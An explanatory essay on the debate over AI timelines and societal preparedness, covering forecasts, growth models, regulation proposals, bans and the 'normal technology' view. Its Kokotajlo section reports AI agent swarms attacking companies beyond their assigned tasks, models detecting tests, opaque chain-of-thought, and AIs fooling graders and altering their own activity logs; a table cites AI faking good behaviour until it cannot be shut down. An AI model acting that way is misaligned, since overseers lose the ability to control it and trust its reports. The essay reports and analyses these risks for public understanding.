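# Does Society Under-React to Transformative AI? The Debate over Timelines and Preparedness

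## What it would mean for society to under-react

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some researchers, company staff and officials argue that it could arrive within years and that governments, institutions and the public are doing far too little to prepare. Others reply that change will come more slowly than forecast, that the alarm is hype or serves the people who raise it, or that acting early would do more harm than good.

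The dispute is hard to settle because judging a response too small requires some estimate of what is coming. Engineers who think a levee is too low can point to records of past floods. Transformative AI has no such record, so the estimate is also disputed. A government's inaction is hard to interpret too, because the government may have missed the danger or may have considered the forecasts and not believed them.

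### A forecast, a measurement and a judgment

People who say society under-reacts to transformative AI are making three claims. The first is a forecast that transformative AI may arrive within a given time. The second is a measurement of how much society is doing to prepare. The third is a judgment that this is too little, given the probability of transformative AI, the stakes, and the lead time between deciding on a protective measure and having it work.

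People often make all three claims together, as in a TIME opinion piece from autumn 2024 prompted by a US Senate hearing with former OpenAI insiders. Its forecast comes from one of the witnesses, William Saunders, who thought that AI able to match humans at any cognitive task might be as little as three years away. Its measurement is that the United States had almost no regulatory oversight of the companies trying to build it. Its judgment is that Washington must start taking the prospect seriously, with transparency and security rules for those companies. But the writer also says these rules would be sensible even if such AI were not a possibility. If so, the case for them doesn't depend on the forecast, and a reader who thinks the technology is fifty years off could support every one of them.

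Someone can also accept the forecast and the measurement but reject the judgment. Suppose an official in a labour ministry thinks there is a one-in-three chance that AI will replace much of office work within ten years, and admits that her ministry has done almost nothing about it. She may still think this is about right for now, because she expects job losses to show up in wages and vacancies well before they peak, and the ministry can widen unemployment insurance when they do. A colleague who accepts the same odds and facts may disagree simply because he thinks the legislation would take too long.

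The two differ over lead time, and a somewhat better forecast of AI would not resolve their disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) partly agree with each. They would let labour policy respond to effects officials can observe, but they warn that retraining capacity, portable benefits and room in the budget for better insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so governments have to prepare them in advance. They also note that two decision-makers with identical forecasts can reach different conclusions because they value different things or tolerate different risks. In wargames in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined the AI in question and how much lead time they believed they had.

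Someone who doubts the early dates can still think the preparations are inadequate. Other writers have listed problems that a sudden explosion of machine intelligence could bring, including destructive technologies and the concentration of power. *Preparing despite uncertainty the grand challenges of AI* examines what that list means if human-level AI arrives only after 2030. A later arrival leaves more time to prepare, but it does not by itself show that anyone is preparing.

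The word "society" can mislead any measurement of under-reaction, because an accusation that fits a party or a ministry may not fit a whole country. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, accuses one political movement of under-reacting, and grants that many people in politics, business and organised labour have begun to engage with what AI might mean. Attention is also a poor proxy for preparation. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts roughly one wave a year since 2023 in which safety fears dominated the public conversation about AI. A country could go through all of these waves and still have no working safeguards, or it could build good ones with little public attention.

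### What the words mean

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effects, which he compared to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The definition leaves open what the AI can do and how it works. It is also vague, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes in comparing it with three rivals, because nobody has spelled out what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. Some researchers have therefore used numerical thresholds instead. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) sets the threshold at AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. Other researchers use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. An economy could plausibly pass one of these thresholds long before the other.

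Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability to match skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Its definition also varies between users. OpenAI's mission statement refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which adds autonomy and requires "most" work rather than nearly all. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, though not everyone now uses the word this way. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that the most advanced AI should be called "super intelligence". His usage, which Sinha criticises, includes systems that already exist.

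An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually given as a probability distribution rather than a single date. The shape of the distribution matters as much as its median. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For one definition of human-level AI, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Newspapers tend to report the 2047 figure, but an official in 2023 whose safeguard would take four years to build had more reason to look at the 2027 figure.

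Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, so that each advance helps produce the next. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which coined the term "artificial intelligence", already included "self-improvement" by machines among its research tasks. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the limited help that existing systems already give, such as writing code and designing experiments, from the automation of all or nearly all AI research, which is the threshold that worries people. This matters for judging whether society's response is proportionate, because such a loop could shorten the time between the first clear warning and the event itself, in which case measures with long lead times would come too late.

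### Why two forecasts of "AGI" can lie decades apart

Forecasts in the survey by Grace and colleagues depended heavily on how the question was worded. They asked 1,714 of the researchers when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked another 774 when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

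The two forecasts are 69 years apart, although the questions sound almost the same. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines able to do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and offer several possible explanations, but do not claim to know the cause. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, which may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may also have pictured physical work when answering one question but not the other.

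Both survey questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the later date, as the survey defined it, refers to feasibility rather than actual use. Sarma and colleagues instead describe it as an estimate that requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have answered that way by ignoring the instruction, a possibility that Grace and colleagues raise.

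Even when the definition stayed the same, respondents' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents named the year by which they thought the milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and the other half gave the probability that it would be reached by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance 17 years out, and the second group's reached it 34 years out.

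Other studies use different thresholds. The survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, so they could still fall short on some tasks. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is stricter, requiring AI that people can train quickly and affordably to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. It still allows that a weaker AGI may well exist by 2043, and it rates the strict version as rather likely by 2100. A company head who promises "AGI" within a few years and a sceptic who quotes that title may therefore not be contradicting each other.

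Forecasters also predict different stages of the same process. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when productivity, jobs or the balance of power measurably change. Computer scientists usually forecast when the capability will exist, while economists forecast when the economy will change. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. The difference matters for preparedness because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous once it exists, whereas a retraining programme can wait longer. The same forecast can therefore make one measure urgent and leave years to prepare another.

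The dispute is about more than words. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still differ widely on timing and risk. Some researchers reject AGI as a target altogether. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gathers work that disputes the scientific standing of claims about AGI and even the notions of intelligence and generality behind the term. Part of the difficulty is that AI is uneven, expert at some things and poor at others that people find easy. Sarma and colleagues answer that "all tasks at the level of a human expert" remains a coherent target however unevenly AI advances towards it. But unevenness makes progress hard to judge, since a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be close to the target or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

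### From the pause letter to the race

The debate took its present form in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

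By early 2025 the emphasis had moved to competition. In January President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and made American dominance in AI the stated aim of policy. In February, at the successor summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Alarm about AI persisted, and was strongest in September 2026, after a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher.

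### What AI can do in December 2026

AI now produces first-rate mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it working with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists, among other achievements, two solved problems in black hole physics and three working electronic devices designed from scratch. Results are weaker where success is harder to check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor,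 Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that when leading AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

### Four positions

Disagreement over preparedness has settled into four broad positions.

- Society is under-reacting: AI could soon replace human labour in the most valuable fields and transform society very fast, with risks up to human extinction, while the work of preparing remains, in the argument of 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, "tractable but neglected".
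- Institutions will have time to adapt: Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without acting as autonomous, superintelligent beings.
- The alarm is hype or self-interest: the linguist Emily Bender, for instance, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term was a marketing device from the start and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies.
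- Acting early costs more than it saves: rules written before anyone understands the problem can burden start-ups more than established firms and discourage research that nobody will ever be able to count.

A person may hold more than one of these views. Someone who thinks the companies exaggerate may also oppose early regulation because they believe it would entrench those companies. Kapoor and colleagues think society has time to adapt, because they expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also want dramatic institutional reform, and they call resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

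## The case that society is under-reacting

People who think society is under-reacting to transformative AI do not need to know when it will arrive. Their strongest argument has four steps:

1. Transformative AI could plausibly arrive within years.
2. The institutions that would have to cope with it need years to prepare.
3. Some of the choices it would force on them would be impossible to reverse.
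4. So preparation has to begin before anyone can be certain that transformative AI is coming.

The conclusion also needs a premise about cost, which people who make the argument usually supply. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) write in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50 if transformative AI came soon. It is worth building if the probability of transformative AI coming soon is above 2%. If the safeguard costs 25, that probability has to exceed 50%. The argument is therefore very strong for cheap measures and much weaker for expensive ones. People who share the alarm still disagree a good deal about how expensive a measure the evidence can justify.

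That institutions move slowly is the easiest part of this case to document. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites the European Union's AI Act, which took more than three years to pass while the technology kept speeding up. But the paper also warns that the Act will be hard to amend and may prove premature, tying institutions to a course that AI does not follow. If laws are slow to make and correct, governments have reason to start early but also to fear starting with the wrong rule.

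### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), two researchers at the organisation Forethought, give the fullest version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They ask readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course.

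The danger in the example is that technology speeds up while people keep their usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to living through the century's inventions at their normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions' schedules would not speed up either. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

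To show that AI could cause such a speed-up, they compare the growth of two workforces. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. For AI they multiply several trends, as they stood in early 2025:

- The computing power in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Together these made training more than ten times as effective each year.
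- The cost of running a model of a given ability fell about tenfold a year.
- The hardware available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year.

If each copy of an AI model needs a tenth as much computing power and there is 2.5 times as much hardware, companies can run 25 times as many equally capable copies. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, so the paper claims that AI research effort grows 600 times faster than human research effort, which grows at 4%. The ratio compares growth rates, so it doesn't show how much research AI does today. The faster growth starts to matter at parity, when AI contributes as much research thinking as all human researchers combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one. From then on, total research effort would grow at nearly the AI rate.

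They then ask how much extra research effort a century in a decade would take, using a standard model from growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology, *A* is its level, *S* is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find. When research effort grows 4% a year, technology settles into growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. To make technology grow ten times as fast for a decade, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold at once and then grow 40% a year. That growth multiplies research effort by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of roughly 600-fold.

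Their conservative scenario produces far more than that. They assume that training runs stop growing at parity, that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and that hardware for running models doubles each year. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (One passage in the paper says ten billion, but that doesn't match fivefold annual growth.) In their aggressive scenario, each generation of AI also improves the software of the next, and the increase is a hundred trillion-fold. They give such a loop a roughly even chance of continuing to accelerate.

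With a margin that wide, errors in the individual trends hardly matter. The conclusion depends much more on how far thinking can replace experiments, since an extra million AI researchers cannot make a drug trial finish sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that fields such as mathematics could supply much of the century's progress without laboratories, and that abundant AI researchers would design far better experiments and simulate many others instead of running them. To be safe, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold.

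A footnote gives the result for a different equation, in which additional researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments. The ten million-fold increase then raises the growth of technology to 19.6% a year, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A tenfold speed-up needs 15%. They concede that the case then "no longer seems clear". Changing the equation therefore removes nearly all of a margin that had looked enormous, and nobody can yet check which equation is right against data from a world with such an increase.

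MacAskill and Moorhouse expected mathematics to speed up before laboratory science, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 fit that prediction. But expert reviewers still reject the papers that AI agents write when doing open-ended research on their own, so as of late 2026 AI had not matched human researchers even in AI research, which needs no wet laboratory. Inventions would also take time to spread beyond the places that make them.

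### What cannot wait for help from AI

Many people who expect superintelligence think preparation comes down to alignment, meaning getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. They reason that no other preparation will matter if alignment fails, and that superintelligence can solve the remaining problems if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. They see little point in searching for more drug candidates by hand if AI will soon search far faster. They would also mostly put off preparing for nanotechnology and for technology that reshapes human preferences, because they expect both to come late.

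They think waiting would be a mistake for most of the "grand challenges" they list. Some would arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence could help. Others might arrive later, but the best chance to deal with them would already have passed.

| Grand challenge | Example | Why it may not wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | An AI fakes good behaviour until nobody can shut it down | Arrives early |
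| Highly destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, or swarms of insect-sized armed drones | Arrives early |
| Concentration of power | A ruler's automated army that never refuses an order | Arrives early, and the chance to agree limits passes |
| Epistemic disruption | Cheap, skilled persuasion on behalf of any falsehood | Arrives early |
| Lock-in of values | A regime staffed by copies of one permanently loyal AI | The chance to act passes |
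| AI agents and digital minds | Legal rights for AIs that may or may not be sentient | The chance to act passes |
| Space governance | One country claims most of the solar system's resources | The chance to act passes |
| New competitive pressures | The countries least careful about safety grow fastest | The chance to act passes |
| Abundance | Enormous new wealth reaches only a few people | Not placed in either group |
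| Unknown unknowns | Discoveries that overturn present plans | Not placed in either group |

One reason opportunities to act are lost is that early rules last. The last major space treaty has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. Diplomats who see asteroid mining as far off and unimportant could therefore set the terms for an industry that later becomes far larger than Earth's entire economy.

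Other opportunities to prepare will pass because people need time to act. Superintelligence could draft a treaty in seconds, but governments would still have to negotiate it. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so whoever is in office when an intelligence explosion starts will probably stay there for much of it. They will also rely on what they already know, since they may not be able to learn quickly enough once it is under way.

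One reason to act early is that nobody yet knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of getting there first and China has a 20% chance. China should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting wealth and power to a 20% chance of all of it, because the gamble could leave it with nothing. The United States should prefer a guaranteed 80% for the same reason. Both therefore gain from promising to share before the race ends, but the winner would have no reason to make that promise afterward.

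The argument explains why rivals should negotiate early, but an early agreement protects them only if it lasts after one side no longer needs it. That side would have little reason to keep the agreement unless somebody could enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible would be "very challenging", and suggest that AI itself might help.

Much of the preparation they recommend is modest: access to the best AI models for civil servants, more experts on each challenge, and AI tools that check arguments or make forecasts. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century and could easily start in the next ten years, but they add that little would be lost by doing much of this work if it never came. They compare waiting for certainty to trying to buy home insurance after smoke has appeared under the kitchen door. For measures this modest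 the argument is strong, even for a reader who thinks their growth model is far too optimistic.

### Rules that tighten as AI improves

"Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress," published in *Science* in May 2024 by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, calls society's response "incommensurate with the possibility of rapid, transformative progress" that many experts expect. Its 25 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Daniel Kahneman and several of China's leading AI researchers. It says AI could surpass people in many critical fields in the 2020s or 2030s. As a measure of the shortfall, it cites estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, when investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year.

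The publication figure is a limited measure. It leaves out unpublished safety work inside companies, and no one knows what the right percentage would be. The paper is more persuasive about what governments lacked in 2024, when most rules for advanced AI were voluntary and excluded military systems and models still in development.

Its authors asked for:

- at least a third of AI research budgets, at big technology companies and public funders alike, to go to safety and ethical use
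- protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reports, and a register of the most advanced systems
- access for outside auditors to a model's inner workings from the start of development
- safety cases, in which a developer has to show that its plans keep risks within acceptable limits
- legal liability for harms that developers could have foreseen and prevented
- governments able to license the development of exceptionally capable AI, and to halt it if necessary.

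One proposal for handling disagreement about timing is to write rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches stated levels of capability. Strict requirements would apply quickly if progress is fast and relax if it slows. People who expect transformative AI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2070 could in principle support the same law, because the second group would expect most of it not to take effect for decades.

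These triggers depend on measuring a model's capabilities, which is difficult. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that fails a task in one setting may manage it in another. A trigger that depends on such tests could go off too late. They propose setting the triggers well below the dangerous level and putting the burden of proof on the developer. That makes the system safer, but strict rules would sometimes apply to harmless models, so the scheme would restrict more than its "only if needed" design suggests.

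### When the evidence gets harder to see

In September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research itself (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said that AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies, and guessed that they had about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. Human staff, he said, would then resemble the board of directors of a company whose employees were all AIs, relying on those AIs to explain what was going on.

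Kokotajlo pointed to the recent attack on the AI company Hugging Face by about a thousand AI agents, which called themselves the "Swarm". He said the agents knew that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks and carried on anyway, even though they had received some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. He added that automated research would involve swarms hundreds of times larger.

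His main worry was that people are losing the ability to notice such behaviour, and he gave three causes:

- AIs increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their conduct in tests will soon reveal almost nothing about their conduct elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to follow a model's thinking by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, and that is becoming less informative.
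- AIs are becoming superhuman hackers, and some have already tried to fool grading systems and alter records of their own activity.

A government that delays a decision usually learns more in the meantime. If Kokotajlo is right, waiting is a worse plan with AI, because evidence about the systems would become less trustworthy as they grew more dangerous. A year without apparent problems would therefore be less reassuring in 2028 than in 2025.

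The same reasoning creates a problem for him, because if good test results count for almost nothing, it is hard to see what a company could show to prove its AI was safe. The Hugging Face attack also supports only part of the argument, because people discovered it. His fear about what a far more capable swarm could hide in a year or two is a forecast.

His first recommendation, much greater transparency, partly answers this, since outside investigators could examine real incidents as well as test scores. He said there had been several rogue swarms, at least one of which seriously compromised OpenAI's internal systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was allowed to investigate only one of the incidents and had six days on the premises.

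His second recommendation was to move computing power away from the race to automate research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to about 10%. The freed computing power could go to safety research and to serving customers at lower prices. He also proposed a test of whether a promised slowdown was real, which was that progress towards automated research should visibly slow at both companies. Publishing incident reports would burden companies little by comparison, so someone who finds 2028 implausible could easily accept the first recommendation and reject the second.

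### The demand for a prohibition

Others who share the alarm think slowing down is not enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on AI risk for more than two decades, wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI argues that AI will not stop at the human level, because computers are faster and easier to expand than brains. It thinks a system that capable will very probably pursue goals, and that with present methods those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. MIRI therefore believes that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It adds that the pace of AI has caught governments and voters "flat-footed".

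Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that testing models before release and controlling exports are far from enough to meet the threat. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then agree a "trust but verify" treaty with other countries. Its members would use sanctions, export controls and intelligence sharing against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. The former British defence secretary Des Browne wants Britain to act first. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Browne recalls that before the first atomic test, physicists calculated the chance of igniting the atmosphere and found it extraordinarily small. No one has made a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and many of the field's leading scientists are warning that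 they could not control it.

Miotti thinks countries could verify a ban because advanced AI needs so much industry. One company in Taiwan makes almost all the best chips, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and satellites can see the data centres. But as algorithms improve and chips become more efficient, building superintelligence may take far less equipment, leaving inspectors much less to look for. He therefore thinks a ban is urgent whether or not superintelligence is close.

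CFG, which also thinks there is little time to act, is much less confident about verification. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a harmless chatbot or a military system. Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons also supports something weaker than a ban. Treaties slowed their spread, and no one has used one in war since 1945, but nine countries now have them. By Miotti's own account, a similar record with superintelligence would be a disaster, because a single uncontrolled system could be enough to cause one.

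A prohibition also needs stronger premises than the four-step argument supplies. Home insurance costs little if the house never burns down, but a ban on superintelligence that would have been safe could deprive the world of decades of medical and economic progress. The case for a ban therefore depends on thinking that disaster is likely, or that nobody could learn in time whether a system was safe. MIRI holds both views. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the risk of AI takeover seriously but also want superintelligence to help with the other challenges, and they suggest that starting an intelligence explosion sooner might make its peak less abrupt. Kokotajlo's position is between these two. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that he and his colleagues wanted to spread the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, so that society had time to prepare.

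### Why people might under-react

If the danger is as great as these writers believe, they need to explain why so many informed people do so little about it. Several explanations appeal to bias, but none of them shows that these people are mistaken, because people who are right to be calm may have the same habits of mind as people who are wrong to be.

One explanation for under-reaction is that people underestimate exponential growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the length of machine-learning task AI could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. Suppose that length starts at one hour and reaches two hours after seven months. Someone who expects it to keep growing by an hour every seven months will predict seven hours after three and a half years, but six doublings give 64 hours. The error is easy to make and hard to notice early on, when the two forecasts are still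 close.

But this reasoning holds only while the doubling continues, and real exponential growth eventually stops. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to reach power limits within a decade. The reasoning also requires that the quantity doubling is the one that matters, and longer tasks in a test may not bring equally large changes in the economy. The bias explains casual public indifference better than it explains expert doubt, since the economists who expect slow change work with compound growth every day.

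A second explanation is that people wait for others to show alarm. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when two actors beside them pretended not to care. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, concludes that people fear looking foolish more than wasting effort. In his view, a fire alarm works because everyone hears it and can leave without embarrassment. He predicts that there will never be an equivalent for AI, because each sign of danger will be open to argument.

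Yudkowsky adds that experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped to achieve it. A reader's reply to *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* shows that such cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because a forecast can look absurd afterwards and still have been reasonable and unbiased. If someone rolls a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up, the expected number of remaining rolls is always 20, even just before the 1 appears. Yudkowsky's advice still holds, though, since there is no point in waiting for a sign that a breakthrough is near if the time just before it looks like any other.

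The claim about embarrassment has held up less well. In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), a long reply to Yudkowsky, Grace, who led the large survey of AI experts, questions whether fire alarms work the way he describes. According to a summary of the reply, people often ignore them. Grace agrees that groups are less cautious than they should be, but she thinks the causes are broader than shame and that a single alarm matters less than Yudkowsky supposes.

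Since 2023, expressing alarm about AI has become respectable. The heads of the leading AI companies have signed a warning about extinction. In March 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, AI leaders and former presidents and prime ministers declared, in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), that the gap in AI governance was "becoming a crisis". ControlAI (2026) counted more than 110 British lawmakers in its coalition. If fear of looking foolish had been the main obstacle, governments should have acted much more quickly than they did. This is a rough test, but it suggests that either something else is holding officials back or they have heard the warnings and do not believe them.

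MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a remedy that does not depend on settling this. When each advance is modest, no single one seems to justify a change of policy, so they propose agreeing beforehand on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. An agreed threshold would also help sceptics, who could name the evidence that would change their minds before anyone knew whether it would appear.

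A third explanation is political. A minister who pays for a safeguard this year bears the cost now, while the benefit may go to a successor. If the safeguard works, voters see nothing happen. These incentives discourage preparation for imaginary dangers as much as for real ones. They also explain inaction less well if the shortest forecasts are right. If AI research has an even chance of being fully automated by the end of 2028, the consequences could begin before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029. A president who believed that would have selfish reasons to prepare, so inaction looks more like disbelief than short-sightedness.

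Some people who expect transformative AI soon feel that they are living through February 2020 again, a comparison that combines all of these explanations. The World Health Organization had declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January, but daily life in most Western countries hardly changed for weeks. People who had calculated how fast cases were doubling and begun to stock up looked eccentric. By late March, much of Europe was in lockdown.

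The comparison with COVID-19 shows that when a harm doubles faster than a government can respond, waiting until the harm is obvious means acting too late. But the comparison fits AI poorly in other respects. By February 2020 the virus had already overwhelmed hospitals in Wuhan, and epidemiologists could measure how fast the harm was growing. AI researchers mostly measure the growth of capability and have to infer the harm. Epidemiologists also knew from earlier pandemics what a new virus could do, while AI researchers have no past superintelligence to study.

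People also remember February 2020 because the alarm turned out to be justified. In 2009, governments reacted quickly to swine flu, but the pandemic proved milder than they had feared, and several were left with millions of vaccine doses they did not need. Early 2009 would have looked just as much like the start of a catastrophe.

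## The case that institutions will have time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to change society and that people can steer the change as it happens. Most arguments for alarm assume instead that AI will change society soon after it becomes capable of doing so. The essay has become the best-known alternative to forecasts of imminent superintelligence.

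Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI a "normal" technology, a word that misleads many readers, since electricity was also normal in their sense and still transformed how almost everyone lives. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that will determine its own future and ours. Their claim is both a forecast that people can keep control of AI as a tool and a recommendation that they do so. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it would have hidden their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception.

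### Four stages, each with a speed limit

On this view, AI progress consists of four processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and firms, laws and social norms adapt to it. In slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, Narayanan matched each stage with a way to measure it and the obstacles that slow it down.

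| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | A capable system may still be unreliable |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
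| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Benchmarks measure invention, but people often misread them as measuring the later stages, when a technology is put to use. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions. The tasks whose automation would change the profession most, such as preparing a legal filing, are the hardest to test because they have no single right answer.

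Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the limit on innovation is self-driving cars. AlphaZero took a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Engineers improved self-driving cars through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, and the better data from those drives improved the software. This took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever errors have serious consequences and the task is hard to simulate. They add that much of what an organisation knows has never been written down, so AI may have to learn it on the job, one organisation at a time.

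On adoption, they draw on their earlier survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Caution about newer tools seems justified given failures like that of a sepsis-prediction tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting sepsis that doctors were already treating.

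Diffusion was the slow part with electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, its benefits still hardly showed in productivity figures. Factory owners found that electrifying an existing factory saved them little. The gains came when they rearranged factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people, which took years of trial and error in many industries.

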